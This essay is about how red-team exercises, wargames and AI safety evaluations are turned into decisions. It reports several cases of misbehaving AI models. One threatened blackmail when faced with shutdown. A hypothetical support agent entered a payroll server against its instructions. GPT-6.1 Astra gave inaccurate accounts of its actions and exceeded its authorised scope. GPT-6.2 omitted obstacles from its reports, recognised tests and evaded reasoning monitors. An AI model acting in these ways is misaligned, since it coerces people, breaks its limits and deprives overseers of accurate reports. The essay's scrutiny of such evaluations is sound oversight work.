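A single case can show that a behaviour is possible. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails from a man who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. That July, the UK AI Security Institute complained that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

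Researchers who run these tests reply that they are testing what a model can do, not predicting what it will do in ordinary use. This is a good defence of the claim that blackmail can happen, but not of headlines that imply it will. A blackmail rate from a scenario built to produce blackmail is of very little use for estimating the risk in an ordinary office.

The organisers need to count events across repeated runs to say how often they happen. In the reruns that suggested the portal's refusal was one cause, the agent entered payroll in 12 of 50 runs with the refusal and in three of 50 without it. The rate with the refusal is 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 37.

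A prediction needs figures that no exercise can supply. Suppose the help desk expects 20 tickets a year that contain a payroll password, and the portal will refuse access during one of them. At the rates above, and if the tickets are independent, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is

1 − (0.76 × 0.94¹⁹) ≈ 0.77

If the company repairs the portal so that it never refuses, the yearly risk of a break-in is still 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71 per cent. Refusals do cause break-ins, but they are too rare to account for much of that risk. A report that identified only the cause would have led the company to repair the wrong thing. The forecast also assumes that the agent behaves at work as it did in the exercise. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside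 the settings in which researchers tested the model.

Wargames between people are in a worse position, since organisers seldom play them more than a few times. In a paper included in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a Military Operations Research Society working group report, John Hanley argues that one play of a wargame can no more predict the outcome of a war than one baseball game can predict the score and injuries of the next. He still thinks a single play is useful, because players consider many moves they don't make and learn which factors are likely to matter. An analyst can report those factors as things to investigate without assigning them probabilities.

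### Games that look valid

The working group's main warning was about unsound games with convincing results. It called a wargame valid if the sponsor's objectives suited a game and drove its design, if play followed the design, and if the reporting was honest and complete. It judged utility separately, by whether the sponsor accepts the game, people act on it, and participants gain something. The group hypothesised that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker" into poor decisions. An obviously bad game is less dangerous because a sponsor will probably ignore it.

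Half the group therefore spent its time imagining how to design a deceptive game. Designers could leave cyberattacks out of a game about missiles, allow too few turns for a problem to develop, or put advocates of a concept on the team that adjudicates it. They could also omit inconvenient parts of the play from the report. Similarly, a manager who wanted to launch the support agent early could pick 20 tickets with no passwords in them, and the agent would pass even with fair rulings and complete logs.

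Few of these tricks need a dishonest person. The group thought that, at best, the deception comes from people who are sure they are right and want to keep out anything that might contradict them. It cites three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. Wargames meet all three conditions, but so does a great deal of honest work, and the group accepts that the conditions don't prove deception. Experienced wargamers imagined the tricks on its list, so the list doesn't show how often anyone uses them.

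One member of the group, Gil Cardona, gave the sponsor "the key vote in terms of validity" and counted a game as valid if the sponsor leaves with the objectives met. That test fails in the case the group was worried about, because a sponsor misled by a game will also leave satisfied.

Downes-Martin gives two examples of this pressure. In the middle of a major game, he watched a senior officer from the game director's own organisation join the sponsor's representative in changing the design over the director's objections. Analysts could no longer compare what happened before and after the change, and the game lost information the sponsor needed. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play. Such people may once have been good at designing games, but he thinks they lose the skill over years in management and remain confident that they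 have it.

Downes-Martin advises a director who can't stop a change to explain briefly what it will damage, obey if ordered to, and record in the report who asked for it and what it did. It is better to prevent the conflict by interviewing the sponsor for about an hour beforehand. The director asks what she wants, why she wants it, why she doesn't already have it, and when she is leaving her post. The last question matters because the analysts have to finish while she can still use the results. He also wants the game's budget to be outside the sponsor's control.

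These are one man's experiences, and the people he overruled or criticised might describe the same events differently. His suggestions would take little effort to adopt, even if such interference is rare.

### Why the sponsor should still be there

Downes-Martin's experience suggests that it is safer to involve the sponsor before the report is ready. A sponsor's staff once told him what the sponsor's top priority was and saw no need for a meeting. He insisted on one, and the sponsor flatly contradicted them. A game based on the staff's account would have addressed the wrong priority.

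Results also go unused if the person who must act on them had no part in the exercise. The working group recommends involving the sponsor from design to final report, and lists excluding the decision maker until the last briefing as one way to build a deceptive game. It found that stakeholders rarely read the full report and prefer the hot wash briefing, which it calls analytically invalid. A sponsor who was absent from the exercise is therefore likely to rely on that briefing. She also won't know how much an unwelcome finding depends on one disputed ruling, and may reject the finding because of that ruling or for no reason.

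The group's compromise is to let sponsors and other stakeholders play on the red team but not the blue team, and never to let them adjudicate. A sponsor who has spent a day attacking her own plan will remember its weaknesses. But junior defenders may hesitate to beat the person who decides their promotion, so in a small company she would do better to watch. The group also suggests keeping a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that she finds the results easier to accept. This is risky because she will learn little from a game that never contradicts her. It is enough to use her vocabulary and tell her bad news as it arrives.

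For the support agent, the head of IT should choose the question, approve the rules and hear the players' reasons. She should have no say over which tickets the agent gets, how the adjudicator rules or which findings reach the report.

### RAND's games about advanced AI

Policy games on advanced AI have to draw recommendations from discussion, without a real system to test. In *Infinite Potential*, RAND reports on seven two-hour games it ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the US president's senior security officials. They faced a Chinese propaganda campaign that exploited anger about AI's effect on jobs and safety, followed by physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Note-takers recorded the discussions on a standard template, and RAND looked for themes that recurred across the games.

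One recommendation is that the government should build the ability to attribute such attacks quickly and to share information about them across agencies. The scenario blurred the lines between protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage, and the players struggled to agree quickly enough on who was responsible and how to respond. The recommendation is based on the interpretation that slow attribution held up the response.

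The players may have been slow for other reasons. Some had never worked in government, and two hours leaves little time to learn a scenario and manage a crisis in it. They may have disagreed about what to do and used the missing evidence as a reason to put off the argument. RAND's designers also created part of the difficulty by deciding how ambiguous the clues were.

A few more games could help distinguish between these explanations. If half the groups learned at the start that China was responsible and still took as long to respond as the other half, faster attribution would not speed up the response. The government would need options it could use before it knew who was responsible, such as protecting data centres. RAND's separate recommendation for clear escalation strategies might then deserve priority.

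The games support the claim that a group of informed people can get stuck in this way. The same trouble recurred, so it probably wasn't peculiar to one group. The games don't measure how often real officials would get stuck, and they provide no evidence that China would try such a campaign, because China's actions came from the scenario.

Another of RAND's findings, attributed to the players, is that hostile propaganda succeeds because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. This is harder to trace to play, because the players were acting as officials and their decisions can't show why members of the public believe something. The idea must have come from the scenario, the people running it or the players' existing opinions. It may well be correct, and surveys could test it. The military working group's list of common faults in reports includes attributing a finding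 to the players when it didn't result from their interaction.

RAND started and paid for the work itself, so no outside sponsor could press for a particular answer. But no official had asked the question, which makes it easier for officials to ignore the report.

### Who can hold back a model

AI developers also have to turn test results into decisions, usually under commercial pressure. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that developers usually test a model, fix it and test it again before they decide whether to release it. The people who built the model are therefore often the first to read a red team's findings.

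On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". By contrast, OpenAI had advertised the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

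The new model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Perhaps the training that made it persistent also made it ignore limits, but OpenAI still had to investigate the cause. OpenAI was right to hold the model back before it found the cause, which it needed to know in order to repair the model. If a new model misbehaves more often than the one customers already have, that is enough reason for a company to hold it back.

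Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set its standard before it saw the results. Jain said that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal's report of the remark didn't name the evaluations. Any flexibility in the standard did no visible harm here, because the company chose the cautious option, but it would also let the company pass the next model with a similar score.

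That question came up within two months. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These omissions resemble one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1.

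The fault may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have weighed it against improvements elsewhere. Competition may also have influenced OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic, its main rival, was due to list its shares. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the scores of GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests, with the limit it applied to each.

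The scores are also harder to interpret than before, because GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The blogger concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the similar scores alone can't establish that it does.

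OpenAI sets named thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but crossing one doesn't necessarily stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. The company can also restrict access instead of choosing between release and delay. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, it said it would initially limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

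Outsiders can't easily tell who at a developer can insist on a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company's nonprofit parent kept full control of safety and security decisions under commitments to state attorneys general. If so, the nonprofit is accountable for those decisions, including how quickly the company resumes testing after an incident. Developers could make this clearer by naming, before testing begins, who will see the unedited results and who can stop a release without the product team's consent.

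### Evaluators inside the companies

After the break-ins of summer 2026, developers promised to let outsiders see more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can look for problems the company has made no claims about.

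On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive.

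Other outside evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, and evaluators on the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

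OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in the largest run of one kind of training. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

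According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw it as a retreat. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward, and the attestation rule gives OpenAI a say over what the public hears from them.

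Financial ties between a developer and its evaluator create a conflict of interest that better access won't remove. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds. This resembles Downes-Martin's advice to keep a game's budget away from its sponsor.

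These arrangements make it harder for a company to mislead the public about its tests, and METR's terms at Anthropic are the stronger of the two. But the right to publish doesn't let an evaluator delay a release. A warning will have most effect if it comes out before the launch, so developers should commit to giving evaluators the results, and time to respond, before deciding whether to launch.

### Should the person who led the exercise advise?

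A facilitator knows things that no report fully captures, such as which finding followed a hint and which players had stopped taking the scenario seriously. If decision-makers leave the facilitator out, nobody in the room may notice when a manager relies on a weak result. A director should also say at the start if another method would answer the sponsor's question better than a game.

Players who know that the facilitator will recommend a course of action may suspect him of steering them towards it. He also has a reason to overrate the exercise after working on it for weeks. And a person who is good at running discussions may know little about payroll or network security.

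The two roles already overlap in RAND's series. In *Infinite Potential*, the report on an earlier scenario, a simulated National Security Advisor facilitates the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). This is a natural way to run a simulated meeting of officials, but it gives the facilitator the role of someone who advises the president. If the facilitator frames the choices during play, analysts shouldn't treat the players' agreement with that framing as independent support for it.

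Ideally, the facilitator advises on the evidence and someone else recommends the action. He can tell the head of IT that the break-in rates are fairly reliable and that the explanation for the missed alert is a guess. The people affected by the decision, such as the payroll manager, should compare the options. A company too small to divide the work can have him write down the findings and have a colleague check them against the log before he recommends anything.

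### The recommendation on the support agent

A weak version might read:

> The exercise showed that the agent is unsafe and that staff are not ready for AI-driven attacks. The company should strengthen its controls, improve training and monitor the situation closely before it expands its use of AI.

The head of IT can't tell from this what happened, how often, or what she should do on Monday. She could approve it and change nothing. A sound version takes a position and shows what would change it:

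> We recommend starting the agent on ordinary tickets once the network blocks it from the payroll server, and having people handle payroll tickets for now. The agent's instructions put payroll off limits, but it used a password from a ticket to enter that server in 12 of 50 runs when the staff portal refused access, and in three of 50 when the portal worked, so repairing the portal would not be enough. We don't know why the agent ignores the ban or how often real tickets contain passwords. The one shift we tested marked the alert as harmless, so the company should not rely on staff to catch a break-in. The head of network security will install the block by 1 March, and a colleague will try to get round it. The payroll manager will count the passwords in last year's tickets by the same date. The head of IT will decide about payroll tickets on 1 April, after 300 test runs with different tickets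 that contain passwords. If the agent tries to enter the server in any of those runs, people will continue to handle payroll tickets.
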